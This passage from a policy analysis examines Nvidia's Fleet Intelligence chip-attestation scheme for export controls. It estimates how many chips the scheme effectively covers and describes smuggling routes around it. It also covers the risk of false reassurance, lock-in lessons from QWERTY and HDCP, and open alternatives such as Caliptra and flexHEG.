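| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The total stock divides in much the same way. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five makers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia made about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing power, because its chips are more powerful than average. A scheme limited to Nvidia therefore looks considerably broader if its sponsor counts computing power instead of chips.

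These figures are estimates, since most makers do not publish their sales. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Its database leaves out the smaller makers and still counts retired chips, and a chip's speed in use can differ from its rated peak. None of these problems is large enough to cast doubt on Nvidia's majority.

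Nvidia's share in late 2026 is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter at 2 million H100-equivalents, about twice the figure for the end of 2025. It also estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Google's shipments therefore seem to have grown about as fast as the whole market, which suggests that its share has stayed near a fifth. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

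Google's size complicates the choice between depth and breadth. If every TPU had the feature, Google enrolled them all, and the chance of detection were 80%, coverage would rise by 17 points, more than from raising Nvidia's enrolment to 50% in the example above. Google could do this with a single decision, because it owns most of its TPUs. But 80% is too high, because Google would be vouching for its own chips. At 20%, Google would add only about 4 points.

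### How many of Nvidia's chips are enrolled

When Nvidia reported more than 100,000 GPUs on Fleet Intelligence, it gave no total for comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The enrolled chips would be about 1.4% of those 7 million.

Epoch AI checked Huang's numbers using the revenue Nvidia reports from AI computing. It split that revenue among chip models based on the company's comments to investors, then divided by estimated prices. This gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The total is within about 2% of Huang's, but the Blackwell figure is 15% lower than his, and Epoch AI does not fully explain the difference.

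Nvidia has sold many more chips since then. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one B200, a common Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the table would be about 1.2 million B200s. If Nvidia had only kept up that rate, it would have shipped around 12 million Hopper and later chips by the end of November 2026, and the enrolled share would be about 0.8%. Sales have almost certainly grown, which would make the share even smaller.

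It is also unclear what Nvidia counts as one GPU. Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so Epoch AI halved the number. Nvidia hasn't said which way it counted the GPUs on Fleet Intelligence. If it counted as Huang did, 100,000 GPUs could be as few as 50,000 chips.

Fleet Intelligence provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so some enrolled chips may not count. By Huang's figures, Blackwells made up 43% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025 and provided about 65% of their combined computing power. The 70% in the worked example is therefore realistic, and the actual share should rise as Nvidia sells newer chips.

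These estimates replace the illustrative ones. If Nvidia makes 66% of AI computing power, 0.8% of that power is both capable of attestation and enrolled, and the chance of detection is still 80%, then effective coverage is about 0.4%, compared with a nominal 66%. Other plausible inputs give results between about 0.2% and 0.8%. The chance of detection is the least certain input, because nobody has measured it.

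Nvidia's new requirement should raise the figure by a limited amount, because it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. Even if all of that 18% were Nvidia chips belonging to neoclouds, and every capable chip among them were enrolled, effective coverage would be about 10% (18% × 70% × 80%). The true maximum is lower, because some of the 18% is in data centres that the big American cloud companies run abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

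### Why the uncovered chips are not a random sample

The formula averages over all chips, so it can overstate how many breaches the scheme would reveal, because breaches are likely to concentrate on chips that nobody checks. Suppose that owners enrol 50% of Nvidia's capable chips overall, but only 5% of the ones that smugglers handle. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the scheme would reveal 28% of breaches on Nvidia's chips if breaches were spread randomly (70% × 50% × 80%), but only 2.8% of actual smuggling (70% × 5% × 80%).

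The easiest way to avoid a check is to buy through a company that doesn't have to enrol. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 157,000 chips allegedly diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, based on indictments and press investigations. In the largest case, involving roughly 80,000 chips, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly sold servers to a front company that passed them on. A rule for neoclouds would not have covered the front company unless it had presented itself as one. The next largest case, involving 50,000 chips, is Megaspeed, which does rent out computing power. So the November requirement, had it existed then, would have applied to about a third of the alleged total, plus any smaller cases that involved cloud companies. Many of these allegations are unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

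Smugglers could also avoid checks by choosing older chips. About half of the 157,000 were B200s, and the rest were mostly Hoppers or the still older A100s, which Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. Nobody was checking either kind, so this split reflects what was for sale. If Nvidia checked only the newer chips, smugglers could return to Hoppers, but they would need about two and a half H100s to replace each B200, and more space and electricity to run them.

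Older chips also become less attractive for the most demanding work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The H100 began shipping in late 2022, so it is now about that age. But Hopper chips such as the H100 can still run existing models for years, so they will lose their value as a way around the scheme only slowly.

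Buyers could also turn to another maker, though this was difficult until recently. Every chip model in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions is Nvidia's. Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres. According to Alphabet's finance chief, quoted by the investor Tunguz, Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and most of the revenue will come in 2027. Smugglers may therefore find it easier to avoid Nvidia just as checks on its chips begin to work.

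### How the coverage needed depends on the aim

For finding smuggled Nvidia chips, the relevant measure is Nvidia's share of the chips that smugglers move, not an average across all makers. That share was close to 100% in the known cases, so a scheme limited to Nvidia loses little for this purpose by leaving out other makers' chips.

Partial coverage can also produce leads out of proportion to its size. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. If each shipment had an independent 10% chance of exposing the smuggler, ten shipments would carry a 65% chance. But if he can tell which chips are subject to checks, he will ship only the others, and the chance will stay near zero however many shipments he makes. Regulators could keep smugglers somewhat uncertain by also inspecting a secret random sample of buyers who are not enrolled.

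CSET expects location checks to help by generating leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs. Setting up a front company, buying weaker chips or faking a location forces a smuggler to spend money and trust more people, even if nobody catches him.

A limit on large training runs, by contrast, fails if even one large enough fleet of chips falls outside it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari describes. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 400 trillion operations per second, so roughly 2,900 of them could reach that total in 100 days. Huawei, the smallest of the five makers, shipped enough computing power in the last quarter of 2025 for about 45 such fleets.

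Even if the limit were much higher, at the level of the most capable models, an Nvidia-only scheme would still miss large fleets. A frontier developer might use 100,000 H100s for one system. In June 2025 the largest known AI data centre was one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. It runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI also found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. At least two fleets big enough to train a leading model therefore contain few or no Nvidia chips.

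China may be approaching the same position. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Epoch's figures for record sites suggest that the computing power of the largest site doubles about every seven months, which would put Colossus 2 at around 1.5 million H100-equivalents and Horinger at around 100,000. This is a rough extrapolation, and Huawei's chips may fall short of their specifications. But it shows why a limit on training would need to cover Huawei despite its tiny market share.

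A scheme with high average coverage can still leave out enough chips for a large fleet. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, so 99% effective coverage would leave out 200,000, enough for two fleets of 100,000 if one owner could gather them. The distribution of the uncovered chips matters more than their number. If they were scattered among thousands of universities and small companies, nobody could easily train a frontier model on them.

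The United States can also cover a large fleet by sending inspectors or demanding records under its own laws, since Amazon and Google cannot hide data centres of this size. A limit that used governance features for Nvidia's customers and inspections for companies with their own chips could work without a feature in every TPU. The agency in charge would have to recognise from the start that it needed both.

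It would be hard to find out afterward which chips a developer had used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. It also records models trained on a mixture of chips, such as Amazon's Nova Pro, which used both Trainium and Nvidia hardware. A developer could do part of a run on enrolled Nvidia chips and the rest on other chips, and a monitor that saw only the Nvidia part would underestimate the run's size.

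### The argument that false coverage makes things worse

Critics could argue that a scheme limited to Nvidia would leave governments worse off than having no scheme. The argument has three premises:

1. Officials will mistake Nvidia's market share, or a large number of enrolled chips, for effective coverage.
2. Because they feel reassured, they will relax other checks or postpone a rule for every maker.
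3. They will learn only late that breaches continued outside the scheme.

The harm depends on how much the scheme detects and how far officials cut existing detection methods. Epoch AI guesses, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about 25% of diverted chips have come to light through indictments or press reports, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Suppose existing methods detect 25% of diverted chips and a new scheme independently detects 4%, for a combined 28%. If officials then cut the existing methods until they detect only 15%, the total falls to 18%, below the original 25%.

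| Detected by the scheme | Detected by other methods | Detected in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 4% | 25% | 28% |
| 4% | 15% | 18% |
| 40% | 15% | 49% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% |

Officials using a scheme that detects 4% are worse off once their other methods detect less than about 22%, whereas a scheme that detects 40% leaves them better off even if they abandon every other method. False coverage is therefore most dangerous in a scheme's early years, when it detects little but may already have a good reputation.

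Evidence from December 2026 suggests that officials do not overestimate how much an Nvidia-only scheme covers. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee about the new tracking requirement, but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Lawmakers were not reassured. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard from Huang and Nvidia's general counsel in private, then compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the Chip Security Act for the defence bill on the day of the public hearing.

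But those lawmakers were in the middle of a scandal, when it is easy to be sceptical, and attention will fade. An official who reads in 2028 that Fleet Intelligence covers a million GPUs may not ask what fraction of Nvidia's chips that is. CSET's complaint about neglected shortcomings also suggests that people may expect too much of location checks.

Nothing public suggests that BIS has cut an inspection because of Fleet Intelligence, though the requirement is only days old. BIS has plenty of reason to rely on a cheap substitute for inspections, because its resources are extremely constrained, according to Transformer. Some advocates, including IAPS, also present tracking as a reason to relax other rules. Doing so would be sensible if officials had a good estimate of effective coverage, but a mistake if they relied on Nvidia's market share instead.

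Judging from the smuggling cases, Nvidia often learns of diversion late. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff, to confirm that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the chips among the alleged diversions to China. If the broker who described the deal was telling the truth, the inspection did not prevent the diversion.

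Megaspeed, a larger example, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's staff catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage or in transit. But the visits alone could not reveal the difference, because finding it required comparing the count with the number of chips delivered.

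Customs records contained another late warning. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026 and called it consistent with smuggling. The public can also learn of a problem much later than the authorities do. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

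### What happened in other inspection regimes

Older regimes offer better evidence, because their failures are over and investigators have studied them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, examined or investigated Bernard Madoff's investment business five times between 1992 and 2008 without discovering that it was a fraud. Madoff told potential investors about the examinations, and the SEC's inspector general concluded in 2009 that this record had made him more credible and encouraged people to invest with him. Investors took the examinations themselves as evidence that the business was sound, which is very close to the error that the false-coverage argument predicts.

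The part that a scheme leaves uncovered may not be random, as nuclear inspections in Iraq showed. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered an undeclared weapons programme, some of it at the same complex they had been visiting. The agency's checks were reasonably reliable for the declared material, so in terms of the coverage formula the chance of detection was high, but enrolment was low and Iraq had decided what to enrol.

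Ansari recommends the IAEA as a model for governing chips because it relies on making tampering evident instead of trying to make it impossible. This makes sense for enrolled chips, but Iraq evaded IAEA inspectors through the part of its nuclear programme that it had never declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to undeclared activities in states that accept it. A chip scheme would need a similar measure, such as inspections of buyers who have enrolled no chips.

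These cases support the claims that people overrate inspections and learn of problems late, but they are weaker evidence that a reassured regulator cuts its other checks. Madoff's investors skipped checks of their own, but they were not officials. The SEC failed mainly because its staff did poor examinations, whereas Fleet Intelligence could work perfectly and still give a misleading impression because it covers so few chips.

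### Publishing effective coverage

Supporters of starting with Nvidia can reply that the remedy is to publish effective coverage alongside any headline figure. Officials are unlikely to cancel inspections because of a scheme if they read that it covers 0.4% of the world's AI computing power.

Nvidia already has most of the necessary numbers, including how many chips it has shipped of each generation and how many have recently sent Fleet Intelligence a valid report. It could publish these totals every quarter, counting each chip once and separating chips that can attest from those that cannot. If nobody has measured the chance of detection, Nvidia could leave it out and label the result an upper limit. Based on the estimates above, that limit would be about 0.5%.

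The same table should list other makers, with a zero for any that have no feature. Nvidia has no reason to compile the table and its competitors have no reason to help, so BIS or an independent body would have to do it. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers behind a ping-based system, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. A record of those locations would supply the denominator that Nvidia's count lacks and reveal a gap like Megaspeed's as soon as it opened.

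Selection is harder to correct because data on the enrolled chips don't show how often the others go missing. The IRS, the US tax authority, has the same problem with people who hide income, so it audits a random sample of returns to help estimate unpaid tax. BIS could similarly inspect a random sample of buyers, including those with no enrolled chips, and compare what it found with the delivery records. If inspectors visited 300 randomly chosen sites and found no missing chips, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sites had any. They would learn less about the total number of missing chips, because one large smuggler could account for many of them.

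Publishing coverage figures could show smugglers where the gaps are. A breakdown by country and buyer would be especially useful to them, so BIS could limit those details to its own staff and the relevant committees of Congress. The totals are much less sensitive, because Nvidia already states publicly which chip generations NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence can attest, and any smuggler knows whether his own supplier has enrolled.

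## When one company's design becomes the industry's standard

People who hope Nvidia's scheme will become a template and people who fear it will become entrenched both expect regulators, customers and other chip makers to gradually organise their work around a design that Nvidia chose for its own purposes. That design would become a de facto standard, meaning one that an industry follows because of its market position rather than because a standards body or a law chose it. Supporters would say this saves others from duplicating the work, and critics would say it gives Nvidia influence over how its competitors obey the law. Who is right depends mostly on whether others can use the design without Nvidia's permission and whether anyone can replace it if it proves weak.

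### How a first design takes hold

Officials tend to write rules around systems they can already inspect. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to assess possible mechanisms, and Fleet Intelligence would probably be the largest working example. Fleet Intelligence could also become standard through audits, because Nvidia's foreign neoclouds will use its reports to answer BIS. Auditors who get used to those reports will probably want later ones in the same form, even if no rule requires it.

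Customers also have commercial reasons to adopt the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. Other firms are writing software for Nvidia's system. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced a free library that collects signed evidence from Nvidia's chips and sends it to Nvidia's server for checking. Software like this is a small investment that would lose value if the industry moved to another system.

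Economists call the result lock-in. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why typists still used a layout from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Neither side could gain by changing alone, and retraining everyone was expensive.

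W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between two technologies one after another, in random order. Each has a personal favourite, but each also benefits from choosing what earlier people chose. Someone abandons the favourite once the other technology's lead in users is large enough:

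lead needed = value of the personal preference ÷ benefit from each earlier user

For example, suppose cloud companies are choosing between Nvidia's reporting system and an open one. Half prefer each system, and each company values its preferred system at $100,000 more than the other. Each existing user of a system saves a new user $5,000 in tools and training. Once either system is 20 users ahead, every later company chooses it. If neither starts with a lead, each has a 50% chance of winning. If Nvidia's system starts 10 users ahead, its chance rises to 75%, even though companies' preferences haven't changed.

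Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found little good evidence that the Dvorak layout was faster, and argued that people usually switch when the gains justify the expense and effort. That objection is reasonable for keyboards, because typists benefit from a faster layout, but weaker for governance features. A data-centre owner gains nothing from a location check that is harder to fool, so customers won't demand a better one and a weak design could last until a regulator replaces it.

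Lock-in is easier to escape with chips than with keyboards because the industry replaces its chips every few years. Nvidia can also change its firmware and servers without waiting for new hardware. Lock-in is therefore likely to be strongest in the things that stay the same between generations, such as report formats, auditors' habits and the choice of whose server gives the answer.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that companies with large existing networks tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while companies with small networks tend to favour it. By this reasoning, AMD should want a common reporting system and Nvidia should be content with its own. Katz and Shapiro added in a 1986 paper that a technology with an owner willing to invest in it can beat a better one that has no owner. Nvidia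 gives Fleet Intelligence away, and no company has the same reason to subsidise an open alternative.

### Whether Nvidia could use the standard against its rivals

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman made this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). When competitors face higher costs, they charge more or sell less, and the market price goes up. In the simplest case, the dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business.

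The direct cost of location checks is too small for this to matter much. Suppose the checks cost Nvidia $1 per chip and a small competitor $1,000. If the competitor's higher cost raised the price of Nvidia's $30,000 chips by $20, Nvidia would gain $19 on each. On a million chips, that is $19 million, less than 0.1% of the $30 billion they would sell for.

Delay could hurt competitors far more. AMD shipped computing power equal to about 226,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. If 25% of that went abroad at $20,000 per H100-equivalent, a rule that AMD needed three extra months to meet would hold up about $1.1 billion of sales. Some of those customers would buy from Nvidia instead and might not come back. A rule that describes Nvidia's system in detail would cause this kind of delay for competitors, while Nvidia would comply on the first day.

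Nvidia and its trade association resisted a bill that would also cover AMD, which suggests that Nvidia has not so far been trying to burden its rivals. But its incentives change once it has paid for its own system. It might then prefer that all chip makers face a similar duty, and it would certainly prefer a duty modelled on Fleet Intelligence. If the bill passes, Nvidia's comments on the proposed rule should show whether it wants a general requirement or one that matches its product.

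### Who controls the parts of Nvidia's system

In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general description of remote attestation that divides it into several jobs. One party vouches for the device's identity, another supplies the correct fingerprints for its software, and a verifier compares the device's report with those fingerprints. Whoever needs the result then decides what to do with it. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia does every job except the last, which would fall to the customer and BIS.

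| Part | Open or proprietary | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the customer's servers | Open source | The customer runs it |
| Attestation software kit | Open source | Anyone may use or modify it |
| Formats for reports and results | Largely public standards | Standards bodies |
| Chip firmware | Proprietary | Nvidia writes and signs it |
| Chip certificates | Only Nvidia can issue them | Nvidia, which can also revoke them |
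| Reference values | Published, but signed by Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Attestation server | Nvidia's service | Nvidia, though others can run a substitute |
| Fleet Intelligence cloud service | Nvidia's service | Nvidia |

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service is the server that checks attestations. Nvidia runs it inside a protected compartment that can itself be attested. It returns a signed result in a public format called an Entity Attestation Token. Nvidia collects the internet address of each machine that uses the service and the chip's unique identity, and promises to delete these data when it no longer needs them. Nvidia therefore learns something about where individual chips are, even without a timing measurement.

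Other companies can already verify evidence from Nvidia's chips. Intel sells a competing service, Trust Authority, that can do this with its own software, but Intel says the software still depends on Nvidia for the reference values and for confirmation that a chip's certificate is valid. The IETF's guide to attestation resources describes a public Nvidia service that supplies the reference values. Nvidia also offers a version of the system that large customers can run themselves, although NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says access requires an agreement with the company.

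Replacing the server would therefore leave Nvidia with considerable power. A chip could still fail its check if Nvidia revoked a certificate or stopped publishing the reference values for an old firmware version. Nvidia might have a legitimate reason to do either, such as a stolen key or a security flaw. A regulator that relied on the results would still need Nvidia to give notice, explain its decision and keep old reference values available while the chips were in use.

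Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for the H100, even though Confident Security's library collects evidence from that chip and sends it to Nvidia's server. The omission therefore looks more like a product decision than a hardware limit. If Fleet Intelligence became the standard, such decisions by Nvidia would also determine how many older chips an auditor could check.

### What other makers would have to copy, license or replace

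AMD could copy a good deal without Nvidia's permission. Nvidia publishes its attestation kit under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the code and grants rights to the contributors' patents that cover it. Much of the code deals with Nvidia's own drivers and chips, so AMD would benefit more from copying its structure than from reusing the code itself. IAPS and others have also published detailed descriptions of the ping method, which would make it hard for a company to patent the basic idea now.

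Under any rule, AMD would have to replace everything that depends on Nvidia's signature. The wording of the rule would matter most in determining whose server checks the results. If BIS accepted a signed result from any approved verifier, AMD could run its own verifier or use Intel's. If BIS accepted only Fleet Intelligence reports, AMD would need a contract with Nvidia and would have to show its main competitor which customers had AMD chips and where. Nvidia has designed its attestation service to support new kinds of device, but it has not offered to support other companies' AI chips.

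Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have less to copy but would need to disclose more. Outside verifiers could check a TPU only if Google gave them certificates and reference values and updated these with each firmware version. Google now needs to share such information only with customers who want proof that their data are safe. All three companies could probably avoid these disclosures by making the periodic statements that the June version of the bill allows. A de facto standard built by Nvidia might therefore spread only to AMD.

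### What happened with HDCP

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a copy-protection system that Intel developed around 2000, shows how one company's design can become almost compulsory. It encrypts video on the cable between, for example, a disc player and a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. As with attestation, a device must prove it is genuine before another will work with it.

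Film studios wanted their high-definition films protected, and makers of players and televisions wanted their products to show those films. A television without HDCP might show a protected film at low quality or not at all. In 2004 the US Federal Communications Commission approved HDCP as one of 13 technologies for protecting digital television. A court struck down the underlying rule the next year, but HDCP continued to spread. In Europe, the industry's "HD ready" label for televisions required it from 2005. By then manufacturers needed HDCP to sell their products, regardless of what the regulator did.

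An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC, controlled the licences. Manufacturers paid an annual fee and accepted conditions on how their products worked. For instance, a licensed device could not make copies or send protected high-definition video to a device without HDCP. The subsidiary also issued the secret keys, so manufacturers could not build compatible products without it.

Each device had a public list of 40 ones and zeros and a private list of 40 numbers. The authority calculated every private list from a single secret table, 40 numbers by 40. When two devices connected, each added up its private numbers at the positions where the other's public list had a one, and the table ensured that the two sums always matched. The method was fast and took little computing power, but the arithmetic was simple enough to reverse. Researchers showed in 2001 that anyone who collected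 the keys of about 40 devices could work out the whole table.

Someone posted the HDCP master key online in September 2010. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that the leak destroyed both of the system's protections, because anyone could decrypt the video and create keys for unlicensed devices. Cancelling stolen keys could not fix this, since a pirate could make new ones.

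The industry nevertheless kept the HDCP licensing system long after HDCP's original security had failed. Intel said that several hundred licensees would continue with it and that it could sue anyone who sold a device exploiting the leak, according to TechSpot. Princeton CITP expected the same, and judged that HDCP had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". Later versions use stronger cryptography, but many early 4K televisions lacked the version needed to play protected 4K films.

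Nvidia's chips do not have the same weakness. Each has its own secret key, and collecting the keys of 40 chips, or 40,000, does not reveal the key Nvidia uses to sign certificates. A leak of that signing key would be much more serious, because a smuggler could then create certificates for chips that do not exist.

In one respect, such a leak would do more damage than HDCP's did, because forging an attestation takes only software. In *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, Schneier relayed the view that the main danger from the HDCP leak was black-market hardware, because HDCP needed custom circuits. The chip registry could expose a forgery if it recorded every chip's public key at the factory, since the forged certificate would contain a key that did not match the registry's record.

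If every maker depended on one signing authority, a single leaked key would affect them all, as it did with HDCP. If each maker had its own authority, a leak at AMD would not affect Nvidia's chips. Regulators should probably standardise the format of a chip's reply and let each maker keep its own keys.

### The open alternatives in 2026

Several open projects already cover parts of the system. One is Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022 to produce a shared root of trust, the circuitry that holds a chip's identity and measures its firmware at start-up. Its hardware design and firmware are open source, so outsiders can inspect them and any designer can build them into a chip. In 2024 the partners completed the first version and announced a second, whose signatures are meant to resist future quantum computers. A major change to a chip can take about three years from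 design to sale, so chips designed around the first version would reach customers in about 2027.

Caliptra would make it easier to trust several makers equally, because an auditor could study one design. A serious flaw in that design could affect every chip that used it, although each maker would still have its own keys. Caliptra would not make a maker's other firmware public.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is further along. Developed by DMTF, an industry standards body, it defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates and signed measurements. Nvidia's H100 already uses it. The IETF has standardised the next step, a token that carries the verifier's result and has an optional field for latitude and longitude. It has also been developing a common format for reference values, called CoRIM, which Nvidia supports.

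None of these standards specifies how a landmark server should time a chip's reply or convert the delay into a distance. These steps matter most for export controls, and Nvidia's undisclosed method could become the standard for them by default. A specification could be short, but it would have to define the message, the time the chip may take to sign it, and what a landmark must record.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA, describes a "guarantee processor" that would monitor the chip's activity and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that would reveal or respond to tampering. The design would be open to inspection, and the components would work with different companies' accelerators. The clearest difference from Nvidia's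 system is that updates would need approval from several parties named in advance, whereas Nvidia alone can approve new firmware for its system.

FlexHEG is still a proposal (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chip makers begin serious work. If they began in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier development between about 2030 and late 2034.

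A version of flexHEG added to finished chips would be quicker, and outside companies might be able to build it into the network controller, the part that connects a chip to others. But a smuggler could detach an added part more easily than one inside the chip. However, integrating flexHEG deeply into the chip makes the design harder to audit and to move to another maker's product. Waiting for flexHEG before imposing location checks would mean waiting for a system that does much more than the checks require.

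### Safeguards and what they cost

Rules can state a required result and let each company choose its design. For example, BIS might set a minimum detection speed and a limit on false alarms. Nvidia could meet the rule with Fleet Intelligence and AMD with something else. The June version of the Chip Security Act leans toward this approach, since it does not require pings.

Results-based rules are harder to write and enforce than they look. BIS would have to test several methods instead of one on a small budget, and companies would look for the cheapest method that passed. Vague requirements also leave difficult cases unresolved. CSIS criticized the original bill for not specifying how anyone would verify a chip's location if attackers compromised its protected environment, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. Without a published test and a penalty, approval would depend mostly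 on how well companies write their applications.

Open specifications would let a competitor build a compatible system without a licence, but they take time to write because standards bodies work by agreement. The IETF set up its attestation working group in 2019 and published the token standard in 2025. Large companies can also send more engineers to the meetings, so Nvidia might have more influence over an open standard than its smaller competitors. BIS could shorten the wait by adopting SPDM and the token as they are and commissioning only the missing specification for timing. It could also require Nvidia to publish its message formats before accepting Fleet Intelligence reports in audits, which would be easier now than after hundreds of companies had built tools around those formats.

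If a third party certified by BIS ran the servers, as CSET recommends, no chip maker would judge whether its own customers had broken the rules, and AMD would not have to give its customer data to Nvidia.

The operator would need funding and certification, and could itself become hard to replace after a few years, much as Intel's subsidiary did with HDCP. BIS could limit this risk by using fixed-term contracts and owning the software and records. BIS would still have to require chip makers to supply certificates and reference values, because the operator could not produce them.

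CSET separately recommends making one body responsible for tracking each chip through its resales. This would stop each seller from blaming the next buyer. CSET would accept BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties in that role.

Having chip designers keep the records would be quick, because Nvidia already knows who first buys its chips, but it would split the records among companies and strengthen Nvidia's position. BIS could hold all the records in one place, but it would need more staff and would have to protect the database from smugglers and foreign governments. Using third parties would be a compromise between these options, but it would add another contract to supervise.

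The testing period that CSET proposes would avoid choosing a design too early, but the choice may be largely made before the period ends. Nvidia has already told its foreign neoclouds to enrol, while other makers may spend the testing period building their first prototypes. To give an open system a fair chance, the period would need a fixed end date and results from at least two makers.

All of this takes time, and waiting helps smugglers. An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If location checks stopped one in five, a year's delay would let through 45,000 more at that rate. BIS could avoid most of that by accepting Nvidia's system at once and setting the approval to expire after, for example, three years unless the system met the open specification by then. Nvidia would bear the cost of a possible redesign, and BIS would have to be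 willing to let the approval lapse with perhaps a million chips enrolled.

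## What makes a one-company scheme spread or stall

An expiry date for Nvidia's system, or an open specification to replace it, would help only if someone with power still wanted the next step when the time came. The case for starting with Nvidia depends on the first step making a rule for every chip maker more likely. If it has no such effect, the scheme only regulates Nvidia, and if it makes a general rule less likely, people who want one should oppose the scheme.

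### How a first step can lead to a general rule

Climate policy has a well-developed theory of such sequences. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues argued that governments can choose early policies that remove the obstacles to stricter ones. They studied Germany and California and grouped the obstacles into cost, conflict over who gains and loses, weak institutions, and the fear that others will free-ride. Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, for example, enlarged the market for solar panels and helped make them cheaper. They also created a group of companies and panel owners with a reason to defend the policy.

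Location checks on Nvidia's chips would remove few of the obstacles to rules for every chip maker. Cost is a minor obstacle, because a ping system is already cheap. BIS would learn little about operating such a system, because Nvidia runs the service itself and BIS sees the records only in audits. California's air regulator, by contrast, gained skill over decades of regulating car exhaust before it opened a carbon market in 2013. Free-riding would get worse, because AMD could sell to buyers who dislike the checks.

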